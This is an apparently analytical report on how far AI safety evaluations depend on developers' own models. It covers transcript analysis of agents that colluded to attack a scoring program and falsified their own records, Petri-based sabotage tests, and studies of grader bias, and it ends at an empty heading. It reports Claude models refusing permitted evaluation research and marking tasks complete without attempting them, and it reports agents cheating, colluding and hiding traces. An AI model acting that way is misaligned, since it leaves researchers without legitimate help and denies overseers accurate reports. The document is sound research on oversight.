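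The investigators then had another analysis agent review the episode, and its reading was even more charitable than the first. It said that the first analysis may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because the agent under investigation had obtained approval from the message board and may have thought that the repository's owner approved too. The board's approval came from the other agents, most of which were taking part in the attack. The investigators saw no evidence that either analysis agent had lied or deliberately played the episode down.

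Wijk and colleagues also worry that Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Because the bias may run in both directions, readers can't correct for it by assuming that everything was somewhat worse than the report describes.

The third weakness is that the investigators had no protection against an analysis agent that deliberately misled them. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about this might have made it more likely to collude with them again. When METR (2026) evaluated Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR published this result in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve. Cheating on a task is different from lying about another agent's transcript, so the June result doesn't show that Sol deceived the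 investigators. The investigators noticed no specific lies, but they aren't confident that they would have.

The investigators also accidentally got a small test of how much Sol missed. They knew that the agent that founded the message board had altered its own transcript, but Sol's sweep for altered transcripts missed it. They found several other such misses. They think Sol missed these alterations mainly because they were complex and hard to follow, which would explain the misses without any dishonesty by Sol.

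### Which findings rest on checked records

Some of the investigators' checks didn't depend on Sol's judgement. For example, the transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. They then picked 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times. Their estimates were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten between clock sightings. In a larger test, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to reconstruct them. The median error was 12 seconds, although the worst was about nine hours. The order of events is therefore fairly reliable, except in stretches where agents rarely saw a clock.

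The main findings vary a lot in how much they depend on Sol.

| Finding | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main board | A text search for the board's address | OpenAI ran the search on its own logs |
| Agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | Text patterns that sorted the board's entries | Analysis agents wrote most of the patterns, and people checked only samples |
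| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol's labels on the transcripts | The total depends on what Sol counted as taking part |
| Most agents that joined wanted information about the scoring program | Sol's labels on 100 transcripts, plus quoted reasoning | The investigators had no time to inspect the labels in detail |
| At least 96 agents altered their own transcripts | Sol's sweep and a follow-up analysis | The true number is probably higher |
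| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | Sol's sweeps found only a few weak examples | Sol may have missed or excused stronger ones |

The finding about motives is one of the report's main conclusions, but its statistical support is fairly weak. Sol tagged 97 of the 100 agents as wanting information about the scoring program, but it also tagged 89 as wanting solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts. When an analysis agent had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose the first for about 60% and the second for 30%. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI puts more weight on the second, writing that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The quoted reasoning clearly shows that at least some agents wanted to fool the scoring program, but the claim that this was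 the main motive for most of them rests on labels that nobody had time to check.

The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is weaker still, because it depends on Sol not having missed anything. Sol described a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was deceptive, so its reports are poor evidence that deception was rare. Wijk and colleagues say that their scans can't rule out stronger examples. OpenAI's researchers told them that separate monitoring systems had so far found nothing notable, but this is OpenAI's own account of unfinished work.

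Sol's charitable bias matters less for another negative finding, that the investigators found no agents that tried to warn people about the attack. Their sweep produced ten hits, of which three to six were real, and in each of those the agent briefly considered raising the alarm but didn't. A model biased in the agents' favour would be more likely to exaggerate such examples than to overlook them. The bias therefore gives no reason to think that Sol missed many warnings, though Sol could still have missed some through ordinary error.

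The altered transcripts raise a different problem, because a person reading a falsified entry sees the same false record as Sol. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They argue that if agents had gone on to hide whole episodes, there would probably be intermediate cases, and they found none. The argument is reasonable, but they relied on Sol to look for those cases too.

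Evidence from outside OpenAI supports the transcripts on one event. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. OpenAI's technical report provides much less independent confirmation, because the investigators relied partly on OpenAI's timeline for technical details of the attack, and OpenAI says their assessment informed its own analysis. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* says OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning, so readers can't use it to check what the investigators say about motives.

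### Whether another developer's model would have helped

Wijk and colleagues name only OpenAI models when describing their methods. They used Sol for most of the work and GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same model line, to sort messages by topic. A model from Anthropic or Google DeepMind could have read at least a sample of the same transcripts.

A second model from another company would have helped most with the third weakness. If Sol tended to protect copies of itself or closely related models, that model would be less likely to share the tendency. This isn't guaranteed, since agents from other companies have also built improvised message boards, and a model might side with AI agents in general. But a second model covering for the agents would have to leave out the same things as Sol without knowing what Sol had written, and the investigators could look into any differences between the two accounts.

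Whether a second model would have written less charitable summaries depends on why Sol's were charitable. Sol may have described the agents charitably because similar training had led it to treat their behaviour as reasonable. In that case, a model with different training might have described the malicious submission more plainly. But any language model that reads millions of tokens of an agent's reasoning may start to describe events from the agent's point of view, and then a second model would do the same. The investigators could have tested this easily by giving the same episode to models from several companies and comparing the summaries with one written by a person.

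With a second model, the investigators could also have roughly estimated how much both models missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, catch a second batch, and count how many already have marks. Suppose the transcripts contain 40 serious attempts to deceive people, and Sol and another model each find 20. If their errors are independent, about 10 attempts will appear on both lists, and the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is correct. The investigators would have found 30 attempts and would know that about 10 were still missing.

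If the two models tend to notice the same things, the estimate is too low. With 16 attempts on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The two lists together contain 24, so the investigators would think they had missed one attempt when they had missed 16. Experiments have found that models from different companies often make correlated errors, so investigators should treat such an estimate as a minimum.

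People could have checked more reliably by reading a random sample of the sections in which Sol had found nothing. If they read 300 and found no deception, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such sections contained deception a person would recognise. The investigators read some randomly chosen passages but found short ones hard to understand without a lot of context, so reading even 300 sections would have taken many days.

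Using another company's model would also have required OpenAI's permission. The transcripts contained an unreleased model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI was unwilling to publish more than 30 passages of it. It would probably have been even less willing to send all of it to a competitor's servers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could have read the transcripts on OpenAI's own machines. It might have been less capable than Sol, but it could still have reread the most important episodes, starting with the malicious code submission that two copies of Sol had described too favorably.

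## The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests built on Anthropic's Petri

METR and Redwood used a developer's model to read records of past events. In UK AISI's sabotage tests, a developer's model also creates most of the events. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would secretly undermine AI safety research while appearing to help with it. They were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. UK AISI ran the tests on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 played the users and simulated the computer systems for all four models, including itself.

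### How a Petri audit works

A researcher first writes a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language the situation to create and the behaviour to look for. One example in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tests whether a model acting as a financial adviser will try to protect its current goals. Following this seed, the auditor model poses as a partner in a wealth management firm and asks for portfolio recommendations. It also plants a file revealing that, from the next day, the adviser will have new instructions to favour high-risk investments for every client.

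The auditor model writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), gives the target tools to use, and sends it messages as the user. When the target uses a tool to open a file, the auditor makes up the file's contents and sends them back as the tool's output.

If the target refuses, or remarks that this looks like a test, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier turn and try another approach. The target keeps no record of the abandoned attempt. One seed can produce several branches, and a target may refuse on the first and cooperate on the third. UK AISI therefore reports results for the last branch, for any branch, and as an average across all branches.

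After the conversation, a grader (the "judge" in Petri's documentation) scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dozens of dimensions, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation. It first picks out relevant passages and writes its assessment from them, which makes it less likely to invent details. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones. Anthropic warns that the grader may miss subtle misalignment, and strongly recommends that people testing a new behaviour also read a representative sample of transcripts.

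### What UK AISI changed and checked

UK AISI wrote its own scenarios. In each one, the target works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has to change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model. For example, it might have to write training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. A target that objected to this goal could sabotage the work by writing weak data. The scenarios vary the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the model being changed is the target itself, and whether the target works alone or with a user.

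Without enough guidance, Petri's auditor model tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools and return obviously fake results. UK AISI therefore gave the target model a fixed set of tools and a detailed system prompt that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as Anthropic might use it internally. To find out how Claude Code works, the researchers routed its requests to Anthropic through a proxy and read them. An evaluator can do this as an ordinary user, without asking the developer for its source code.

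The scaffold could not fix everything, because Sonnet 4.5 still made up the tool results and, in the interactive scenarios, wrote the user's messages. Anthropic found the word "curious" 233 times as often in messages from Petri's auditor as in real users' messages, and a target could learn to recognise that style.

To check whether the simulation was convincing, UK AISI took logs of its staff using Claude Code, had a model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks through its scaffold. It then showed a Claude model one real log and one simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. Pre-release Opus 4.5 did best, answering correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the other Claude models did worse than chance. In a separate comparison, Sonnet 4.5 judged the original Petri's transcripts to be more test-like than those from UK AISI's version in 74% of cases.

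This was a good check because Anthropic did not help choose the comparison data. The tasks were also the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation or from the model doing the tasks. But the check did not include GPT-5, so the executive summary's claim that "all models" performed near chance applies only to the three Claude models.

The check also covered only ordinary coding tasks. The Claude models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, and often pointed to the high stakes. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, and use environment-driven awareness for the kind that comes from flaws in the simulation. An evaluator can fix a fake-looking file, but it's much harder to disguise a request to retrain an AI model's values, since models rarely receive such requests in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses the same distinction and credits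 it to the UK AISI team, so each group has borrowed from the other. Petri also runs on Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework.

### What the clean result covers

UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A grader with notes on what sabotage would look like in each scenario flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed a subset of the flagged transcripts and judged every one they reviewed a false alarm. Usually the target had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification. Souly and colleagues think the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario, though they can't completely rule out sabotage.

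That doubt is hard to remove because a competent saboteur would also give a reasonable justification. Anthropic had supplied the Claude models' full reasoning, so reviewers could look there for signs of intent, but for GPT-5 they had only its actions and visible messages.

The larger uncertainty is about the transcripts that the grader didn't flag. Like METR and Redwood's reading of the passages Sol picked out, the human review could expose false alarms but not missed sabotage. Suppose the runs contained 20 real acts of sabotage. If the grader missed 10% of such acts, it would almost certainly have flagged at least one, but if it missed 90%, there would be about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that it flagged none. Nobody knows which miss rate is closer to the truth. People also read only some of the flagged transcripts, so they might not have read a real case even if the grader had flagged it.

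Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was hard to tune without any confirmed cases of sabotage. They could have created some by instructing a model to sabotage a set of tasks in the same scaffold. If the grader then caught 45 of 50 planted cases, its miss rate for that kind of sabotage would be about 10%, and very probably below 22%. Planted sabotage may be cruder than real sabotage, so this estimate would be optimistic, but far better than none. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, as Anthropic recommends, would also have helped. The case study doesn't name the model behind the grader, so readers can't tell whether it shared the Claude models' training.

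The choice of auditor could also have affected the result. UK AISI picked Sonnet 4.5 because it did best in early, informal comparisons. That was a sensible reason, but a Claude model could be expected to do well in a tool that Anthropic had developed largely with Claude models. When Anthropic tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the auditor, the model mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of transcripts. Anthropic suspects that better prompts would improve every auditor.

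A weak auditor makes a target look safe by failing to elicit its bad behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at auditing Sonnet models. Anthropic is cautious about ranking auditors, and an earlier version of the auditor's prompt had produced a different order. Still, the pilot gives some reason to think that an OpenAI auditor might have elicited more bad behaviour from Sonnet 4.5 than Sonnet 4.5 did when auditing itself.

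The scenarios may also test the Claude models better than they test GPT-5, whose result was clean. UK AISI chose the safety-related research goals after seeing how Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 behaved, and the scaffold imitates an Anthropic product being used inside Anthropic.

### Who mentioned being tested

UK AISI used a model to scan the transcripts for any mention, even a hypothetical one, of a possible test. Pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned this in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. People again checked only the flagged transcripts, so all four figures may be too low.

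Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but it was at least as good at recognising tests. When UK AISI asked the models directly to tell sabotage tests from real use, Opus 4.5 was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate in some settings.

The count is harder to interpret because the auditor may roll a conversation back when the target seems to suspect a test. The final branches therefore contain fewer mentions of testing. Souly and colleagues point out that the auditor might be finding a branch where it fails to detect the target's suspicion, rather than one where the target has none. They expect this effect to be small with current models.

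GPT-5's rate was zero, but this figure is not comparable with the others. UK AISI had no access to GPT-5's reasoning, where doubts about whether a situation is real are most likely to appear. GPT-5 also writes less visible text than the Claude models when it calls tools, which left little for the scanner to check. The Claude figures without reasoning are not a fair comparison either, because a model with its reasoning switched off may do more of its thinking in its visible messages than a model whose reasoning is only hidden.

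For a fairer comparison, the testers could let the Claude models reason, then remove the reasoning from the transcripts before scanning them. If the Claude models' rates also fell close to zero, GPT-5's rate of zero would mean very little. OpenAI could settle the question more directly by supplying GPT-5's reasoning, as it did for Apollo's test of GPT-5.5.

This problem now affects Anthropic's models too. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had full reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only summaries from Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes provided reasoning or a summary and sometimes neither. The researchers warn that their awareness scores may be less representative for models that reveal less. A developer can therefore lower its model's measured evaluation awareness by showing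 evaluators less of the model's reasoning.

### When Claude refused to help the evaluators

Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help UK AISI with its research. The first time, a researcher asked it in a chat window to format text containing descriptions of the study's scenarios. It replied that it didn't want to assist with research involving deception or measuring harmful capabilities.

On the second occasion, a researcher was using Claude Code to edit transcripts automatically so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 objected that this would mislead models about their situation and harm the integrity of evaluations. It complied after the researcher added a file of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. UK AISI gave the same request to a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, which refused even with the file.

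Souly and colleagues describe these refusals as rare and anecdotal. They hindered UK AISI little, since anyone can format text another way. But both concerned work on evaluations that involve misleading a model, as most realistic alignment tests do. An evaluator that relied on one developer's model would have to justify its research to get the model's help, and the developer controls how that model is trained.

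A model that agreed to help and then did the work badly would be much more dangerous to an evaluator than one that openly refused, because an open refusal is easy to notice. The case study tests for this kind of sabotage. Its scenarios simulate what UK AISI does in practice when it uses Sonnet 4.5 to help with safety research. The case study found no sabotage, which is some reassurance about using the model, subject to the doubts about that result.

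In the simulated scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and pre-release Opus 4.5 refused often, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 rarely did. Refusals depended most on the purpose of the research. For instance, the models sometimes argued that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and worth keeping. The overall refusal rate was no different when the target was the model being changed, though the models sometimes objected to helping train themselves without human oversight.

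These refusals also limit what the sabotage result can show, because a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it. The models that refused most therefore had fewer opportunities to misbehave in the scenarios they most objected to. In the autonomous runs, Sonnet 4.5 and pre-release Opus 4.5 also often called the task-completion tool without attempting the task. Souly and colleagues discuss this under refusals, but a user who saw the task marked as complete would think the work was done unless the model also explained itself.

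### Better simulations need more of the developers' products

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI and Anthropic, published two ways to make Petri more realistic. The first, called DISH, runs the target inside Claude Code itself, or inside OpenAI's or Google's equivalent, instead of imitating Claude Code. It intercepts the traffic so that the auditor can still supply the user's messages and the tool results. This makes the test more dependent on the developer's software, but an independently written substitute would be less like the product people use.

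The second method, critique refinement, raises harder questions about independence. Each time the auditor proposes a message or tool result, a copy of the target model suggests how to make it more realistic. The auditor revises it, and another copy of the target picks the more convincing version. The measure of success is the realism win rate, or how often the target ranks a simulated transcript as more realistic than a real one. A rate of 50% would mean that the target couldn't tell them apart. With the most thorough version of the method used in the main tests, the rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8.

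The target model thus helps to write its own test. One copy of the model could warn another by suggesting changes that reveal the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but didn't investigate it. They expect that evaluators could detect such collusion in current and near-future models.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the model giving the feedback can change a test without any collusion. When GPT-5.5 was the target, the audits drifted further from their seed instructions than with other targets. The researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and the drift shrank only when Opus 4.8 gave the feedback. GPT-5.5 had taken the purpose of the test into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The experiment used only ten seeds, but it shows that changing one supporting model can change the test, even if the target and the written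 scenario stay the same.

Their results also suggest caution about the April case study. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 showed more concerning behaviour in more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6, for example, went along with harmful requests buried in routine work, although it had refused in less realistic audits of the same scenarios, where the harm was stated openly. GPT-5.5, by contrast, behaved better in the realistic audits. So for Claude models in particular, a clean result in an unconvincing simulation may make the model look safer than it is.

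Newer models are also harder to convince that a simulation is real. Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated UK AISI's approach of recreating real coding tasks, using 50 Claude Code transcripts. Neither of their methods alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Pre-release Opus 4.5's accuracy of 62% in the earlier test corresponds to a 38% win rate. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different logs and simulations, but UK AISI will probably have to repeat its validation for each new generation of models.

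Ahlqvist and colleagues improved the grading by averaging scores from Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Petri's creators had found slight evidence that some graders favour their own model family, and averaging reduces the effect of any one family's bias. The human checks still had the same gap as in the case study. To test the awareness graders, people hand-labelled 65 transcripts, but only ones that at least one version of the grader had flagged, so they could not find cases that every version missed. The graders also refused to score a small number of transcripts. If they refuse the most disturbing ones, the results could leave out the worst behaviour.

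### The transfer to Meridian Labs

In May 2026, Anthropic handed the development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes AI evaluation tools. On 8 May, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the move and the release of Petri 3.0. Anthropic said the move would help ensure that Petri "remains independent of any AI lab" and that people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

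The transfer is of limited benefit to evaluators, because Petri was already open source and UK AISI had read and changed its code. Anthropic did give up control of the official version, including the default scenarios, scoring dimensions and prompts. These defaults matter because many users will never change them. A developer that controls a standard test could quietly drop the scenarios its own models fail. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, but it can no longer make such a change alone.

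*Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the new version of Petri, describes the tool as a collaboration with UK AISI's Red Team. Kai Fronsdal, who led the work on the original Petri in an Anthropic fellowship programme, now has positions at both UK AISI and Meridian Labs.

The models that run Petri still come from developers. Users choose the auditor, target and grader, but the documentation's example commands use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, even though the target is an OpenAI model. Meridian Labs can fix bugs in Petri, but it can't retrain Claude to detect a kind of sabotage that the model misses. Developers can also update or withdraw a model, which may make an earlier test impossible to repeat. According to the documentation, they may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, and a sabotage test may require many such requests.

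Four months after the transfer, Ahlqvist and colleagues reported a further, financial tie to Anthropic, which had provided most of the computing power for their experiments. The experiments used Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor almost throughout.

UK AISI could reduce its reliance on any one developer's models fairly easily, because switching auditors in Petri 3.0 means changing one option in a command. Anthropic's 2025 pilot used five models from three developers as both auditor and grader, in all 25 combinations, whereas UK AISI's case study used a single auditor. Rerunning even a sample of the sabotage scenarios with an OpenAI or Google auditor would show whether the clean result depended on Sonnet 4.5. Running an open-weight auditor on UK AISI's own computers would also prevent a developer from cutting off access, though UK AISI would first have to check that the model could run a convincing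 simulation.

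## Experiments on language models that grade their own relatives

A model that grades another model from the same developer may favour the other model's work because the writing resembles its own, or it may miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. A grader from a different developer should reduce the favouritism, but it won't help with mistakes that both developers' models make. Researchers have measured both problems, mostly on tasks such as summarising news, answering exam questions and writing code, where the right answer is easier to establish than in a sabotage test.

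### Whether graders favour their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked which was better. The models chose their own summaries disproportionately often, a tendency known as self-preference. Comparing the models' choices reveals bias even without human ratings. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary in 70% of pairs and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 60% of the same pairs, at least one of them must be wrong about some pairs.

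The researchers also asked each model which summary it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. The versions that recognised their own text better also favoured it more, which suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers say the correlation alone can't prove it.

A good model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates legitimate self-preference, where the grader's own answer is objectively better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. Stronger models gave wrong answers less often, but when they did, their harmful self-preference was more pronounced.

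Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this harmful part is mostly confusion. A model that can't solve a maths problem will also have trouble telling a right solution from a wrong one, so it may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. To test this, they replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader picks the substitute just as often, authorship can't be the reason.

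They applied this control to four earlier studies, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded it. In their rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about 18 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries. Some larger models still favoured themselves. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 23 points more often than other models' wrong answers.

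This is good evidence that graders show less self-preference than earlier studies implied, but it should reassure evaluators only a little, because a grader with no self-preference could still miss every mistake it would have made itself. When a grader accepts any model's wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, the control correctly shows no self-preference, but the wrong answer still passes.

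### Whether graders favour their relatives

Evaluators use a grader from the target model's family more often than they use the target model itself as the grader. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested same-family grading in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A grader from each family compared answers from every pair of families, and no grader scored its own output.

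Their results show that answer quality can easily distort such a measurement. Comparing each grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's were the weakest. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the grader, comparing the support Qwen's answers got from the Qwen grader with the support they got from the other three. Qwen and Yi then had the same bias, 7.6 points, and the average across all four families was 6.7. Adding blind human ratings of quality did not reduce the effect.

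Familiarity seems to explain part of the family effect. Each token of text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to the grader as a token of other text, and accounting for this removed 61% of the effect.

Those models are fairly old, but the bias also appears in newer ones. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models read computer programs and judge whether each would pass a series of tests, then checked the judgments against the actual test results. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

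The ratio for GPT-5 sounds worse than it is, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were accurate and the ratio describes only a small share of them. Its own failures also come from problems it couldn't solve, the situation Roytburg and colleagues warn about. However, Pombal and colleagues say the bias remains when they control for difficulty and the grader's quality. On a simpler benchmark of instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no bias.

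Hiding who wrote an answer does little to stop a model from favouring its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than a panel of outside graders did. The bias fell slightly when the graders could see the models' names.

### Mistakes that models from different developers share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models agree on questions that both get wrong, because their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. The study used 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models,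 they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. Accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy by subtracting the agreement they would expect from two independent models:

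similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models with accuracies a and b on questions with k options, the chance agreement is

a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)

Suppose that two models are each 70% accurate on four-option questions. If they were independent, the chance that both are right would be 0.49, and the chance that both pick the same wrong option would be 0.09/3 = 0.03, so their chance agreement is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly disagree count as more similar than two that disagree confidently.

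Goel and colleagues then had nine graders decide whether 39 models' written answers were correct, without seeing the official answers. Every grader gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for the models' true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the Qwen model 41%.

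Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they marked models' answers against one model's answers instead of the official ones. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those related to it. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the grader marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer to that question is wrong. An evaluator that marks a new model against an older model's answers would therefore tend to underestimate the new model.

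The most relevant test with recent models is *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At 92% accuracy, each grader would make about 80 mistakes in 1,000 pairs. Two graders would share about 6 of those mistakes if their errors were independent, but about 48 at a correlation of 0.56.

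Sharing a developer made little difference to how correlated the graders' errors were. Among the six frontier models in the study, the average error correlation was 0.42 between graders from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, the three graders' accuracy fell to 71% and their error correlation was 0.60.

Shared difficulty seems to explain little of the correlations. They barely changed on the first dataset when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by how often weaker models failed. The researchers don't know what causes the correlations.

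These results can be used to estimate how much Ahlqvist and colleagues gained by averaging grades from two developers' models, Opus 5 and Sol. If n graders have an average error correlation of r, the average of their grades carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent graders. For two graders with a correlation of 0.56, this is about 1.3. Averaging therefore gave little protection against mistakes that both models make. Finding sabotage in a transcript is a different task from choosing the better response, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

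### How training data can make unrelated models into relatives

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, which can create a relationship that isn't obvious from the models' names. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied graders that had also written the target's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, so that each large model had a "student" version of both. The three large models then graded contests between the students.

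To measure bias, Li and colleagues compared the win rate a grader gave its own student with the average of the two graders' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 38%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by 12 points, or 24% of the average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this percentage for both graders in a pair.

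The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the problem doesn't affect every pair. It also weakened when the grader was less closely related to the model that generated the data. The score was 8.9% when the grader was a newer or older model from the same series, and 2.8% when it was a more distant model in the same family.

The graders' accuracy at recognising their students' writing was close to chance, although a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82% of the time. So a grader can favour a relative without being able to identify it, and an evaluator can't rule out the bias by asking the grader who wrote the text. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting reduced the two largest biases but did not eliminate them.

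Even a small proportion of another model's text in the training data can produce some of this bias. Developers rarely disclose where such text came from, so an evaluator that chooses a grader from a different company may still choose one related to the model being graded.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-test

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic's tests included simulated conversations run by an auditor model based on Claude. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

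Favouritism towards Claude is a poor explanation for that result, because it would have pushed the comparison the other way. But, as in UK AISI's sabotage tests, using a Claude auditor could have affected the result, because the auditor might be worse at drawing bad behaviour out of an unfamiliar OpenAI model.

In the exercise, each company tested the other's models with its own evaluation tools. To separate the effect of the auditor from the behaviour of the models, the companies would have had to run both a Claude auditor and a GPT auditor on both sets of models. They could then have compared the two auditors on the same model, as Awuni and colleagues did with graders. This would have revealed differences between the auditors, but not behaviour that both failed to elicit.

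### Panels of graders

The most common remedy is a panel of graders from several developers. It works fairly well against favouritism because each model's bias towards its own family has less influence on the vote. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of graders from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and that the vote was at least as accurate as each member.

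Panels are much less effective against shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent graders. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. An evaluator usually has to check some answers by hand to learn which member is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice when that isn't possible.

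On the main dataset, all nine graders agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Nine independent graders with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often discarded a correct answer. An evaluator may therefore do better to send disagreements to people than to settle them by vote, though people would still not see the mistakes the models make unanimously.

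### Open-weight graders

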